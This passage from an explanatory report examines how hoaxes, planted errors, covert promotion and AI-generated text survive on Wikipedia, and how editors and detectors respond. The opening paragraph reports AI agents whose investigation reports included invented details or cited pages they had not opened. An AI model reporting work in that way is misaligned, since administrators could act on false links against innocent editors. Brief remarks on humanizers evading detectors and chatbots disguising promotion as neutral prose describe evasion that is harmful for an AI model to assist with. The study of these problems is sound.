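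Most of the agents barely investigated. They visited about 30 percent of the required pages, mostly because the starting page loaded automatically. When the researchers added hints about where to look, the agents opened slightly more of the right pages, but their decisions on Wikipedia tasks were no better on average, and five of the eight models did worse.

On the Wikipedia tasks, 14 to 24 percent of each model's attempts also contained made-up details or cited pages the agent had not opened. An administrator investigating sockpuppets would have to check every link in such a report before blocking anyone, and an invented link between two accounts could cast suspicion on an innocent editor.

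## How often promotional and false insertions succeed

The founder's sentence about her water-filter firm succeeds at first if no automated filter or patroller stops it. It is more successful if it is still in the article a year later, if many people read it, or if a newspaper, book or chatbot repeats it. How often these outcomes happen can differ by a factor of a hundred.

### One set of hoaxes, many success rates

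Hoax articles are the best evidence of how widely survival times vary, because editors label them. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied 21,218 English Wikipedia articles in *Disinformation on the Web*, all of which editors had checked as new pages, flagged as hoaxes and deleted. Each was a whole article about an invented person, event or thing, so the set excludes false sentences in genuine articles. Most of the survival times below are measured from when a patroller first checked the article to when an editor flagged it as a hoax.

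| Definition of success | Share of discovered hoaxes |
|---|---|
| No editor flagged it within an hour | 10% |
| It survived a day | 8% |
| It survived a month | 4% |
| It survived a month and averaged at least five views a day | 1.4% (301 articles) |
| It survived more than a year | about 1% |
| It received more than 10,000 views | 0.1% (24 articles) |

By the first definition one hoax in ten succeeded, and by the last about one in 900.

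It is harder to count how often hoaxes are copied elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues used five months of server logs to see which pages sent readers to hoaxes. Most hoaxes had no such incoming links and 7 percent had five or more, but those counts include links from search engines and other Wikipedia articles, and they miss anyone who repeated a hoax without linking to it. A two-sentence article about "Jar'Edo Wens", an invented Aboriginal god, stood for almost ten years, and at least one nonfiction book listed him as real, which required only that its author believe the article.

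A hoax that survived its first day had an even chance of lasting another month and an 18 percent chance of lasting another year. Age itself may not protect a hoax, because editors remove the crude ones first, and those left are either better made or on pages that few people open. Kumar and colleagues could not tell from survival times which explanation applied to a given hoax. Editors tended to remove hoaxes with more daily visitors sooner, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), which gives only modest support to Bruckman's argument that busy pages are safer.

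### Telling a hoax from a real article

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether ordinary readers could spot hoaxes. They paired 64 of the 301 hoaxes that had lasted a month and drawn regular traffic with genuine articles of similar length and layout. Paid online workers saw a pair side by side and had to pick the hoax without searching the web. They were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

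A program trained to recognise hoaxes scored 86 percent on the same pairs. When limited to features a reader could see, such as length and the number of links, it scored 47 percent, no better than guessing. Its advantage came from the creator's earlier edits, how often other articles had already mentioned the subject, and how closely connected the articles it linked to were. Patrollers can look up some of this too, so the 66 percent describes readers better than it describes patrollers.

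The workers tended to suspect short articles. Length was a poor guide, because successful hoaxes had a median of 134 words, compared with 71 for comparable legitimate articles.

The researchers then ran the program on Wikipedia itself and found hoaxes that nobody had noticed. One, about a supposed popcorn entrepreneur named Steve Moertel, had lasted six years and 11 months. The percentages in the table therefore cover only the hoaxes that somebody eventually found. If many old ones remain, the share of all hoaxes that last a year is higher than 1 percent by an unknown amount. The program can't reliably count the remaining hoaxes, because it was right only 92 percent of the time on a test set in which half the articles were hoaxes. If it wrongly flagged 8 percent of genuine articles, that would be more than half a million of the 7 million now on the English edition.

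### Errors planted on purpose

A researcher who plants false claims knows the total number, which the hoax data can't show. Alexander Halavais, a professor, planted errors in Wikipedia, including a claim that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years. He expected the errors to remain, but volunteers removed all of them within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006). This result may overstate how well volunteers detect false claims, because an editor who finds one false edit can open the account's list of contributions and undo the rest.

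In late 2007, the philosopher P.D. Magnus added small false statements to Wikipedia, nearly all of them to biographies of philosophers, and tried to make his edits harder to trace. He reported the results in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (Magnus, 2008) and published the raw data, which list 36 "fibs", in *Fibs in the Wikipedia*. Within 48 hours, editors had removed 15 and marked three as needing a citation. They had done nothing about the other 18, which included claims that Kant's poetry circulated among admirers and that the Vienna Circle invented a card game.

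Even here, the removals weren't all independent. One editor undid the fibs about Santayana, Malcolm and Green, and another undid those about Hempel, Montaigne and Aquinas. A third undid those about Mill and Kierkegaard, plus a second fib that Magnus added to the Mill article to test that editor's diligence. The 15 removals therefore came from at most nine separate discoveries.

*48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson, 2008) reports a median response time of 2 hours and 15 minutes, but this covers only the fibs that somebody dealt with. Since 21 of the 36 fibs were still in the text after two days, three of them with a warning, the median survival time was more than 48 hours. Editors found some fibs by luck. The fib about Hume's wrestling had stood for 52 hours when a vandal added obscenities to the article, and the editor who cleaned them up noticed the fib and tagged it two minutes later.

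Magnus (2023), in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, repeated the test and found "surprisingly similar results". Between the two tests, Wikipedia had gained ClueBot NG and the models that score how likely an edit is to be reverted. Magnus calls the first study's methods crude, and two small tests cannot rule out a modest improvement. But the result is what one would expect if the newer tools mostly catch other kinds of damage.

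The founder's sentence has a citation, which the fibs lacked, so a patroller has one less reason to object to it. Her firm's article also has fewer watchers than the article on Kant. These differences suggest that her sentence would be at least as likely as a fib to survive two days. Neither test ran long enough to show how many fibs would last a year.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), a study of attacks on AI training data, notes that planting malicious edits would be the most accurate way to time their removal, but rejects the experiment as unethical. Readers have not agreed to be misled, volunteers have to clean up the edits, and a false claim can spread before anyone removes it, as the coati's invented name did. Magnus limited the harm by choosing minor details about people long dead. A realistic test of promotion would be harder to justify because it would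 need flattering claims about real firms, and customers might act on some of them.

Researchers can instead time the reverts that editors make anyway. The poisoning study estimated from edits made between January 2021 and June 2022 that about 35 percent of reverts came more than 30 minutes after the edit. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship* (2026) examined 16,381 reverted edits that newcomers had made to articles, and 12,666 of them (77 percent) were reverted within 48 hours. The newcomers themselves undid 1,375 of those. Reverts usually come quickly, but this method misses bad edits that nobody reverts.

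### Errors with a known starting date

When a journal retracts a paper, any Wikipedia article that still relies on it without a warning has a flaw with a known starting date. Researchers can track these flaws for years without inserting false content themselves. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) found 1,181 citations of retracted papers on the English edition, of which 845 needed correction. Editors had added 608 of the 845 before the retraction and 237 after it without noting the retraction. By October 2024, editors had removed 464 and put a warning in the text for 103. The remaining 278, or 33 percent, still had no correction visible in the main text.

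Shi and colleagues used survival analysis to calculate a median time to correction of 3.68 years. This method counts a citation that is still uncorrected after five years as lasting at least five years. Leaving out uncorrected citations would have made editors look much faster. Reading Magnus's two hours as how long a false claim lasts makes the same mistake. Two of the study's other choices make editors look slower. It left out 83 citations that editors had dealt with before the retraction, and it did not count notices in the reference list, where a program called RetractionBot puts its warnings.

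The median time to correction was about 228 days in the physical sciences and 2,720 days, or more than seven years, in the life sciences. Citations that RetractionBot had flagged were corrected sooner. Citations of papers that other scientists had cited heavily tended to stay uncorrected longer, perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative.

Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* quotes Laura Kurek, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan who studies Wikipedia, as saying that the site "eventually gets it right", though she called the delay substantial. However, a third of the citations remained uncorrected.

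These citations are the closest measured comparison to the founder's sentence, since both look properly sourced until someone checks the source. The comparison is still loose. A program can find retractions by searching a public database, but no such list exists for exaggerated claims about water filters. However, readers may recognize a boast by its tone, while a sentence based on a retracted paper usually reads like any other.

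### What an audit of promotion would need

There seems to be no published audit that measures how much promotion survives by drawing a random sample of articles, checking every source and tracing each promotional sentence to the edit that added it. The closest evidence comes from research on AI-written text. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) examined 45 new English articles that two AI detectors had flagged, and judged that eight (18 percent) promoted small businesses, restaurants, websites or similar organisations. Because the sample was small and limited to flagged articles, it does not give a rate for new articles in general.

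Bayer (2025), in *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*, reviewed research that used language models to look for contradictory statements across English Wikipedia. The research estimated that at least 3.3 percent of statements conflict with others on the site. This is a poor measure of promotion, because many of the conflicts are probably honest mistakes or outdated figures, and a flattering sentence that nothing else contradicts would not count. The research does show that language models can help check more articles than people could practically check by hand.

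Even a good audit would measure how much promotion readers see, not how often attempts succeed. A sentence that lasts two years is 730 times as likely to be live on any given day as one that lasts one day, so the sample would contain many durable insertions and hardly any failed ones. To calculate a success rate, the auditors would also have to count the promotional edits that others had already reverted.

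### Why exposed campaigns give no success rate

Known cases of covert promotion are a biased sample, so the years-long campaigns for Woodard and for Portland's clients don't show how often it succeeds. Suppose an agency makes 100 promotional edits. Patrollers revert 60 in the first week, a journalist exposes two after five years, and the other 38 stay unnoticed, so they appear in neither the patrollers' records nor the press. The share that lasted beyond the first week is 40 percent. An estimate based only on the patrollers' records would be zero, because they contain only the reverted edits, while one based only on press reports would be 100 percent, because they contain only the two that lasted five years.

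This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain visible. Collecting more exposed cases doesn't correct it, because the missing cases are the edits that the available methods fail to find.

Some false insertions come to light only by accident. In 2014 the journalist EJ Dickson saw people on Twitter repeating a false claim that she and a friend had put into a Wikipedia article as students, and she confessed. The claim had stood for more than five years, and many people had read it without suspecting anything, according to infoDOCKET's *The Signpost Asks, “How Many More Hoaxes Will Wikipedia Find?”* (2014). If she had not seen the tweets, the claim would probably have stayed off lists of known hoaxes even longer.

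### Estimating what two searches missed

Capture-recapture, a method for estimating how many fish are in a lake, also works on lists of articles. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Take an invented example. One search of Wikipedia finds 200 promotional articles. A second search of the same snapshot finds 150, and 60 articles are in both. The second search therefore found 60 of the first search's 200, or 30 percent. If it also found 30 percent of all the promotional articles, its 150 finds are 30 percent of the total:

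200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500

Together the two searches found 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different articles, which leaves an estimated 210 that neither found. Random variation in the overlap alone would put the total between roughly 420 and 580.

The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, so an article on the first list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. That would rarely hold on Wikipedia. If both searches look for boastful wording, an article full of superlatives will probably be on both lists and a flatly written one on neither. The overlap is then larger than independent searches would produce, and dividing by a larger overlap gives a smaller total. As an extreme example, suppose another 400 promotional articles were written so plainly that neither search could find them. The searches would still return 200 and 150 articles, with 60 on both lists, and the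 estimate would still be 500, when the true number was 900.

The estimate can instead be too high if one search covers mainly companies and the other mainly musicians, because few articles will be on both lists. Both searches also have to use the same definition of promotion and the same copy of the site, since the second search can't find an article that editors deleted after the first.

Capture-recapture estimates of covert promotion would be better if they paired different kinds of evidence. A program that detects promotional tone and a list of articles by blocked paid editors are less likely to miss the same articles than two tone programs are. The program and the list would still both miss a neutrally written article by an account that nobody has connected to a network, so the estimated total is best read as a minimum.

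### Success by type of content

| Type | Accepted at first | Present after a year | Read widely or copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude vandalism | Measured: people and software remove most of it quickly | Inferred: very little | Inferred: little, apart from brief exposure on busy pages |
| Hoax articles | Measured for discovered hoaxes: 8% last a day | Measured for discovered hoaxes: about 1%. Unknown for all hoaxes | Measured in part: 24 of 21,218 had more than 10,000 views |
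| Promotional new articles | Inferred for declared authors: most fail. Unknown for covert ones | Unknown | Unknown |
| Small changes to existing pages | Measured in one small test: 21 of 36 remained after two days | Inferred: many plausible ones last | Unknown beyond single cases |

The inference about declared authors rests on the low acceptance rate that Lumino found for business drafts, some of which were presumably not promotional. Covert articles about real firms probably last longer than hoaxes, because editors can use a web search to find that a popcorn entrepreneur never existed, but searching for a real start-up only confirms that it exists.

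Extrapolating the survival of small changes from two days to a year relies on evidence from citations of retracted papers. Half of these citations went uncorrected for more than three and a half years, even though a public database and a program flagged them. But scientific citations added in good faith may not persist in the same way as paid promotion, and nobody has tracked a representative sample of promotional sentences for a year.

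## How much AI-generated text there is, and what is wrong with it

A paragraph rarely contains proof that a chatbot wrote it, so estimates of how much AI-generated text Wikipedia contains depend mostly on detectors, which are programs that estimate from a text's wording whether AI wrote it.

### How detectors work

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a next word to which it assigns a high probability. Statistical detectors therefore run a language model over a finished text and record the probability it gives each word. Perplexity measures how improbable the words are on average. AI-generated text tends to have low perplexity, because words that are likely under one model are usually likely under another.

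Perplexity alone is a poor test. "The village lies in the north of the district" is easy to predict whoever wrote it, while a chatbot's article on an obscure beetle will contain words that surprise any model. Binoculars, an open-source detector, therefore uses two models. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* gives its score for a text s as

B(s) = log PPL(s) ÷ log X-PPL(s)

The score is PPL, the text's perplexity, divided by X-PPL, the cross-perplexity. X-PPL measures how unexpected one model's predictions for the same passage are under the other model, which indicates how hard the passage is to predict in general. If X-PPL is 2.5 and PPL is 2.0, the score is 0.8, so the wording is more predictable than the subject requires, which suggests AI wrote it. If PPL is 2.6 instead, the score is 1.04, which suggests a person wrote it. The user chooses the score below which a text counts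 as AI-generated.

Trained classifiers learn from examples instead. Developers collect texts they know to be human-written or AI-written and train a model to tell them apart. Pangram, a commercial detector, works this way. A classifier can pick up patterns that nobody thought to measure, but it may do badly on text from chatbots or in genres that were missing from its examples. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) evaluated three leading commercial detectors and found that only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5 percent or less without losing accuracy.

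Many tests overstate how well detectors work because they ask a chatbot to write a whole article from a title, which few experienced editors would do. *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) gave six models more realistic tasks in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese, such as writing a paragraph from retrieved sources, summarising an article for its introduction, or making a biased sentence neutral. It then tested 12 detectors on the results, though not Pangram. Compared with tests on whole articles, accuracy fell by up to 32 percent for statistical detectors and up to 10 percent for classifiers trained on the task. Classifiers trained only on whole articles had learned superficial quirks of chatbots and did poorly on the editing tasks, while those trained on the editing tasks also recognised whole articles.

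Pangram also has weaknesses. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested it on published research abstracts. Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of the abstracts that AI had only lightly edited, but missed more than 96 percent of AI rewrites that had gone through a "humanizer", a program that rewords AI text to disguise it.

### From flagged share to true share

The share of articles that a detector flags is not the share that AI wrote. Let p be the true share, s the detection rate (the share of AI-written articles that the detector catches) and a the false-positive rate. The flagged share f then consists of AI-written articles that the detector catches and human ones that it wrongly flags:

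f = ps + (1 − p)a

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (f − a) ÷ (s − a)

Suppose a detector flags 5 percent of new articles and has a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If it catches 80 percent of AI-written articles, the true share is 4 ÷ 79, or about 5.1 percent. If it catches only half, the true share is 4 ÷ 49, or about 8.2 percent. The table shows how much this estimate also depends on the false-positive rate.

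| False-positive rate | True share if the detector catches 80% | True share if it catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| 1% | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| 3% | 2.6% | 4.3% |

Researchers can estimate the false-positive rate by running a detector on articles written before chatbots existed. The detection rate is much harder to estimate, because they would need articles known to be AI-written that resemble what editors post. The correction also applies only to the group as a whole. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, about one in five of the flagged articles in this example was written by a person, and researchers can't tell from the formula which ones.

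### Estimates for Wikipedia

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* covers 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. The researchers used two detectors, Binoculars and the commercial GPTZero, and set each to flag about 1 percent of articles from before March 2022. GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles, or 5.36 percent, and Binoculars flagged 96. The main estimate, 4.36 percent, is GPTZero's figure minus the 1 percent expected to be false positives. This is a lower bound because it doesn't account for AI-written articles that GPTZero missed. If GPTZero caught 80 percent of the AI-written articles, the estimate rises to 5.5 percent, and if it caught half, to 8.9 percent.

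A capture-recapture calculation gives a rough estimate of the total number of AI-generated articles, including those both detectors missed. Subtracting the 29 false positives expected from each detector leaves 127 and 67 articles. Both detectors flagged 45 articles, probably with few mistakes, because the detectors shared no false positives among the older articles. The estimated total is 127 × 67 ÷ 45, or about 189 articles, 6.5 percent of the sample. The real number is probably higher, because the detectors are unlikely to be independent.

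In *"As many as 5%" of new English Wikipedia articles*, a review in The Signpost, Bayer objected that the researchers never counted how many of the flagged articles survived. Most of the 45 already carried some kind of warning, so the result doesn't show how much AI-generated text readers saw. Bayer also doubted the comparison with older articles, because the researchers had extracted the old and new text with different software, and small differences in formatting can affect detectors. The older articles had also been through years of editing, so a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of them may wrongly flag more of the rough new ones. If it wrongly flagged 3 percent of the new articles, the lower bound would fall from 4.36 to 2.36 percent.

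Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, counted words instead of using AI detectors. They had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, revise the openings of some of Wikipedia's best articles, and noted which common words became more or less frequent. They then looked for the same shifts in real articles on eight broad subjects, using copies from 1 January of each year from 2018 to 2025, and subtracted the trend from before chatbots. In some subjects, the shift was about what would result if GPT-4o mini had revised 1 percent of the text. The estimate depended on which words they counted. It is much lower than the estimate for new articles, partly because most of the text they examined was written before ChatGPT.

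*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) used counts of 379 marker words, which signal LLM use, to estimate that 89 percent of papers in a large biomedical archive had some AI assistance at the end of 2025. Word counts measure any use of AI, including light editing, so many of those papers may have had only a few sentences polished.

The latest estimates for Wikipedia, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in October 2026, come from Pangram. They put AI-generated text at about 20 percent of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15 to 16 percent in early 2026. These figures are not directly comparable with the August 2024 figure because they come from a different detector and include drafts, many of which reviewers will decline.

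The fall could mean that fewer people posted AI-generated text. Editors were discouraging it more firmly, although the English edition's general guideline against it dates only from March 2026, when the fall had already begun, so it can explain little of the change. The fall could also mean that Pangram missed more AI-generated text. If 25 percent of new pages were AI-written in both periods and false positives were negligible, a drop in the detection rate from 80 to 62 percent would lower the flagged share from 20 to 15.5 percent. Newer chatbots or wider use of humanizers might cause such a drop. The flagged shares can't separate the two explanations, but volunteers could help do so by checking every citation in a sample of unflagged pages. If more AI-generated text is slipping through, more of those citations should fail.

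Counts of editors' warnings don't reliably measure how much AI-generated text there is. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) covers all 11,882 tags that marked English Wikipedia pages as AI-generated between October 2024 and September 2026. Editors placed about 190 a month before December 2025 and more than 900 a month afterwards, so tagging rose nearly fivefold around the time that Pangram's estimates fell. Three editors placed about 70 percent of the tags that the researchers could trace to an editor. The number of tags therefore depends heavily on how much time a few people spend tagging, and many tags may be on pages that had existed for years.

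### What the flagged articles got wrong

Wiki Education, a nonprofit that runs courses in which students and others write for Wikipedia, brings in about 19 percent of the English edition's new active editors. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how the nonprofit's chief technology officer, Sage Ross, used Pangram, an AI-text detector, to check the 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 (5.8 percent), none from before ChatGPT's release. About half of Wiki Education's staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the flagged articles by hand.

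Invented sources were less common than expected. Only 7 percent of the flagged articles, about 12, had any, and the rest cited real and relevant publications. But more than two-thirds of the flagged articles contained claims that the cited sources did not support, and in most of them this was true of nearly every cited sentence. Clicking on the footnotes to check that the sources existed would not have revealed this problem.

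*維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林承志, 2026) describes an AI-written passage in the Wikipedia article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The passage cited German and French publications that exist but were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism. Both would look like excellent sources to an editor who reads neither language.

Ross thinks current chatbots can state accurate facts and suggest suitable sources, but that matching a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down" (Wiki Education, *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI*, 2026). This is probably because the chatbot writes a sentence from its training and then adds a reference that fits the subject. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, said at the same event that he had always found something that failed verification in his students' flagged work, and that chatbots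 tend to use free websites rather than authoritative books and articles behind a paywall.

AI seems to cause problems mainly when people use it to draft text. Wiki Education surveyed students in seven classes, who reported 102 uses of AI, including finding sources and spotting gaps in articles. They judged it helpful in 87 percent of those uses. None reported using it to draft text.

Wiki Education's staff moved some of the flagged articles back to draft, cut others to a few sentences and proposed some for deletion. Other Wikipedia editors cancelled several of those proposals, even though the staff had found the articles wholly fabricated.

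Staff checked only the flagged articles, so the result doesn't show how often the other 2,900 would have failed the same test. There is also no good baseline for human-written citations elsewhere. No one measured how many AI-written articles Pangram missed. If it caught half of them and flagged no human-written ones, AI wrote 11.6 percent of the 3,078 articles rather than 5.8 percent.

The evidence on false positives is better. Francesco Salvi and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University, working with Ross and with Robert Cummings of the University of Mississippi, ran student edits from 2015 up to ChatGPT's release through Pangram without giving it the dates. Pangram classified all of them as human. It makes mistakes on bibliographies and outlines, which contain little continuous prose, so Wiki Education now removes the formatting before scanning a text. Pangram's makers give Wiki Education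 access to the program, and Ross chose it and belongs to the research team, so a test by people with no such ties would be useful.

### What happened when students got warnings

In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education began using Pangram to scan participants' edits in near real time. It automatically emailed anyone whose text was flagged, and it told participants in a new training module never to paste a chatbot's output into Wikipedia. The scans produced 1,406 alerts in those six months, only 314 of them for live articles. Most came from early exercises and practice pages, where a warning could reach students before they had published anything.

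Wiki Education supported 6,357 new editors that autumn. It had expected about 25 percent of participants to add AI-generated text to live articles if the earlier trend continued, but only 5 percent triggered an alert there. Wiki Education's July update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), reports that the share of students' contributions flagged by Pangram peaked in spring 2025 and then fell to just above 10 percent. That share is higher than 5 percent because it counts contributions rather than people and includes drafts and exercises, which account for most of Pangram's flags.

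The drop came when the warnings began, which suggests that they worked. But the 25 percent was a projection, and there was no comparison group without warnings. After an email tells them that a detector has caught their text, some students will write their own, while others may reword the chatbot's text until the emails stop. Both responses lower the flagged share. Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to assess how much AI-generated text Pangram misses.

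Its handling of flagged text depends less on whether the detector is right. Staff remove the text from the live article and ask the student to quote the source passage that supports each claim. If the student can, the text may return, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A student whose disguised text gets past Pangram never has to provide these quotes.

### The wider web

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that AI developers use for training. They scored every page with an open version of the AI-text detector Pangram, scored the English pages with a second detector, Binoculars, and corrected for false positives and misses. In August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between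 early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since. It is still far below the estimate in a 2022 report from Europol, the European police agency, that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026, which Axios cites in *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

The detectors' errors vary greatly by language. Binoculars caught only 15 percent of the AI-generated text in a non-English test, so Visokay and colleagues didn't use it on non-English pages. The Wikipedia study of August 2024 had used Binoculars on French, German and Italian articles. It reported lower rates of AI-generated text there than in English, which may be partly because Binoculars missed more of it in those languages.

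Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) gives a much lower figure, 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the share of English-only pages at 32.8 percent a month later. Both teams used the same open version of Pangram, but Pew reported the flagged share without correcting for the detector's errors. Assuming a false-positive rate of 1 percent, misses alone could explain the gap only if the detector caught about 28 percent of AI-written pages. That seems too low for a detector both teams chose to rely on, so they probably also differed in how much AI editing they counted and which pages they included.

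Figures for new pages are higher because they exclude pages written before chatbots. Pew found signs of AI in more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* reports that Graphite, a marketing agency, sampled 55,400 English-language articles and lists from Common Crawl and judged that about half of those published since early 2025 were mostly AI-written. The share had reached 48 percent within two years of ChatGPT's release and then levelled off. This is compatible with the continued growth that Visokay and colleagues found, because each month's new articles add to the AI-written total.

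Wikipedia seems to have much less AI-generated text than the web as a whole. Pangram estimates that 15 to 16 percent of Wikipedia's new articles and drafts were AI-generated in early 2026, while the share for new articles elsewhere is about half. For existing Wikipedia text, Huang and colleagues' estimate of 1 percent dates from January 2025, when the share of web pages was roughly 11 percent, judging by the later growth rate. The methods differ too much to give an exact ratio, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

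Other established sites also had less of it. Visokay and colleagues estimated about 6 percent for American government and university addresses, compared with 29.5 percent for .com addresses. The average was 11.6 percent among the few hundred sites with the most important incoming links, a group that includes Wikimedia's sites, and 27.5 percent among the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local organisations. An editor checking a claim about a regional water-filter firm is likely to use sites like these.

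### Neutral tone becomes cheap

People promoting a company on Wikipedia once had to learn its neutral style or hire someone who knew it, but a chatbot can now write in that style on request. To prepare a test, Quaremba and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite English passages that Wikipedia editors had considered biased. A separate program judged 91 percent of the rewritten sentences and 96 percent of the rewritten paragraphs to be neutral. A simple instruction worked about as well as a detailed one with examples.

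That program assessed style, so it could not detect whether a passage still left out an inconvenient fact. The founder of the water-filter firm could have a chatbot replace "widely regarded as the region's leading maker" with "supplies household filters across the region and opened a second factory to meet demand". The new version has no boastful words, but the claim about demand is still her own.

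Tone has also become a less reliable sign of who is promoting something. Morgenstern and colleagues found that Wikipedia editors most consistently cited promotional or opinionated writing, such as "undue emphasis on significance", as a sign of AI. The high school and university students they surveyed in Vermont cited the opposite, a neutral tone without opinions or emotion. Each group noticed what seemed out of place in its own setting. On Wikipedia, someone with nothing to promote may look like a publicist after pasting in a chatbot's gushing article, and a publicist who asks the chatbot for plain prose may not be suspected of promotion or of using AI.

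The promotional articles that the 2024 study found were clumsy. One cited a winery video on YouTube that had fewer than 100 views. Another described an English estate that was for sale at the time, and nearly all its reference links were dead, including one labelled "fictional". But the researchers looked only at articles that both detectors had flagged, which would tend to leave out the work of anyone skilled enough to revise a chatbot's draft.

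Ross considers the loss of trust among editors the biggest change. Editors used to judge newcomers partly by whether their writing was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject, because these qualities were hard to fake. Someone who could write six clear paragraphs about a beetle had probably read about beetles, so a reviewer with a long queue could reasonably check two of the references and move on. Now a chatbot can produce the same paragraphs for someone who has read nothing about the subject.

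AI also lets one person do much more. One account in the 2024 study created three articles about Albanian conflicts within a day, and the researchers identified all three as AI-generated. An hour before creating an article on an uprising, the account changed the result of a related war from "Mixed Results" to "Victory". Administrators later deleted the flagged articles and banned the user for sockpuppetry. Ross adds that even obscure articles have become targets, because chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly. A promoter can therefore reach a chatbot's users through a page that hardly anyone reads or watches.

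## Rules and checks against AI-generated text

Coherent prose no longer shows that its author knows the subject, so volunteers on the English Wikipedia have made rules for using AI and developed ways to find and remove text that breaks them.

### From a deletion rule to a ban

In August 2025, Wikipedia editors allowed administrators to delete some AI-generated pages without the usual week of discussion. An editor explains in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* that bogus content is a problem if people can generate it faster than volunteers can delete it. The rule, G15, applies only to pages with objective signs of machine writing. One is a chatbot's reply to its user left in the text, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". Another is a reference to a work that does not exist or is unrelated to the subject. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors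 Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the example of beetle research cited in an article on computer science.

The first guideline on writing with AI followed on 24 November 2025. Under it, language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch", as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2025). That left open whether someone could paste a chatbot's paragraphs into an existing article.

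Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models bans using them to generate or rewrite content in new or existing articles, with two exceptions. Editors adopted it on 20 March 2026 by 44 votes to 2, replacing a much narrower one.

The first exception is for copy-editing. Editors may ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing and accept some of them after checking, provided the model adds no content. For example, an editor can accept a chatbot's grammar correction to "the factory open in May", but she has to leave out "to meet growing demand" if the chatbot adds it. The exception originally covered "refinements", but within a week the wording had narrowed to "basic copyedits", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026).

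The second exception, which has its own guideline, is for translating articles from other language editions of Wikipedia. According to heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, the translator must know the foreign language well enough to confirm the translation is correct, remove anything the model invented and check the original article's sources. Editors had reason to be careful, as 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* shows. It describes an organisation, OKA, whose paid translators copied articles into chatbots. Instructions in a spreadsheet for the translators prohibited changing content without checking the chatbot's output, but errors still got into articles.

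Editors can still use AI to look for mistakes under the ban. In December 2025, The Signpost described an editor who asked a chatbot for errors in existing articles. In the article on Licancabur, a volcano on the Chile-Bolivia border, the chatbot found an observatory described as less than 20 km away when it was about 25 km away. The editor corrected the figure.

### Rules in other languages

The Ukrainian edition adopted a similar ban in May 2026. According to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026), its editors may not use language models to create or rewrite articles. They may use them to proofread their own text, to translate if they know both languages and check the result carefully, and for other help such as finding reliable sources. The rules hold the person who posts the text responsible for it.

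The German edition is strict too. In a discussion titled *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience calls the German and English policies "extreme".

A ban has little effect without volunteers to find the text it covers, and the Chinese edition is still organising its clean-up. 林承志 reported in October 2026 that the edition's AI clean-up page, created the month before, was a placeholder, and that a related project on machine-generated content was still being prepared.

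### How volunteers clean up an article

WikiProject AI Cleanup began in 2023, when several editors noticed the same unnatural phrases in different articles and found they could reproduce the style with ChatGPT, according to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*. Early signs included the phrase "stands as a testament" and sections headed "Why is it important?". By 2025 the volunteers were relying more on sentence structure, such as overused lists of three. These details come from Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), an AI-written summary of an interview with Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of the project.

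Wikipedia publishes a guide that lists signs of AI writing, as advice rather than policy. According to the guide, people write this way too, since the models learned from human writing, including Wikipedia.

The project's advice page, *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, suggests searching for several suspicious words together, such as "fostering" and "pivotal". The volunteer then searches the revision history for the edit that added the passage. If the edit dates from before 2023, AI almost certainly did not write the passage, and the guide says volunteers will find such old text "startlingly often". The original edit may also contain stronger evidence of AI use that somebody later removed, such as a chatbot's comment to its user.

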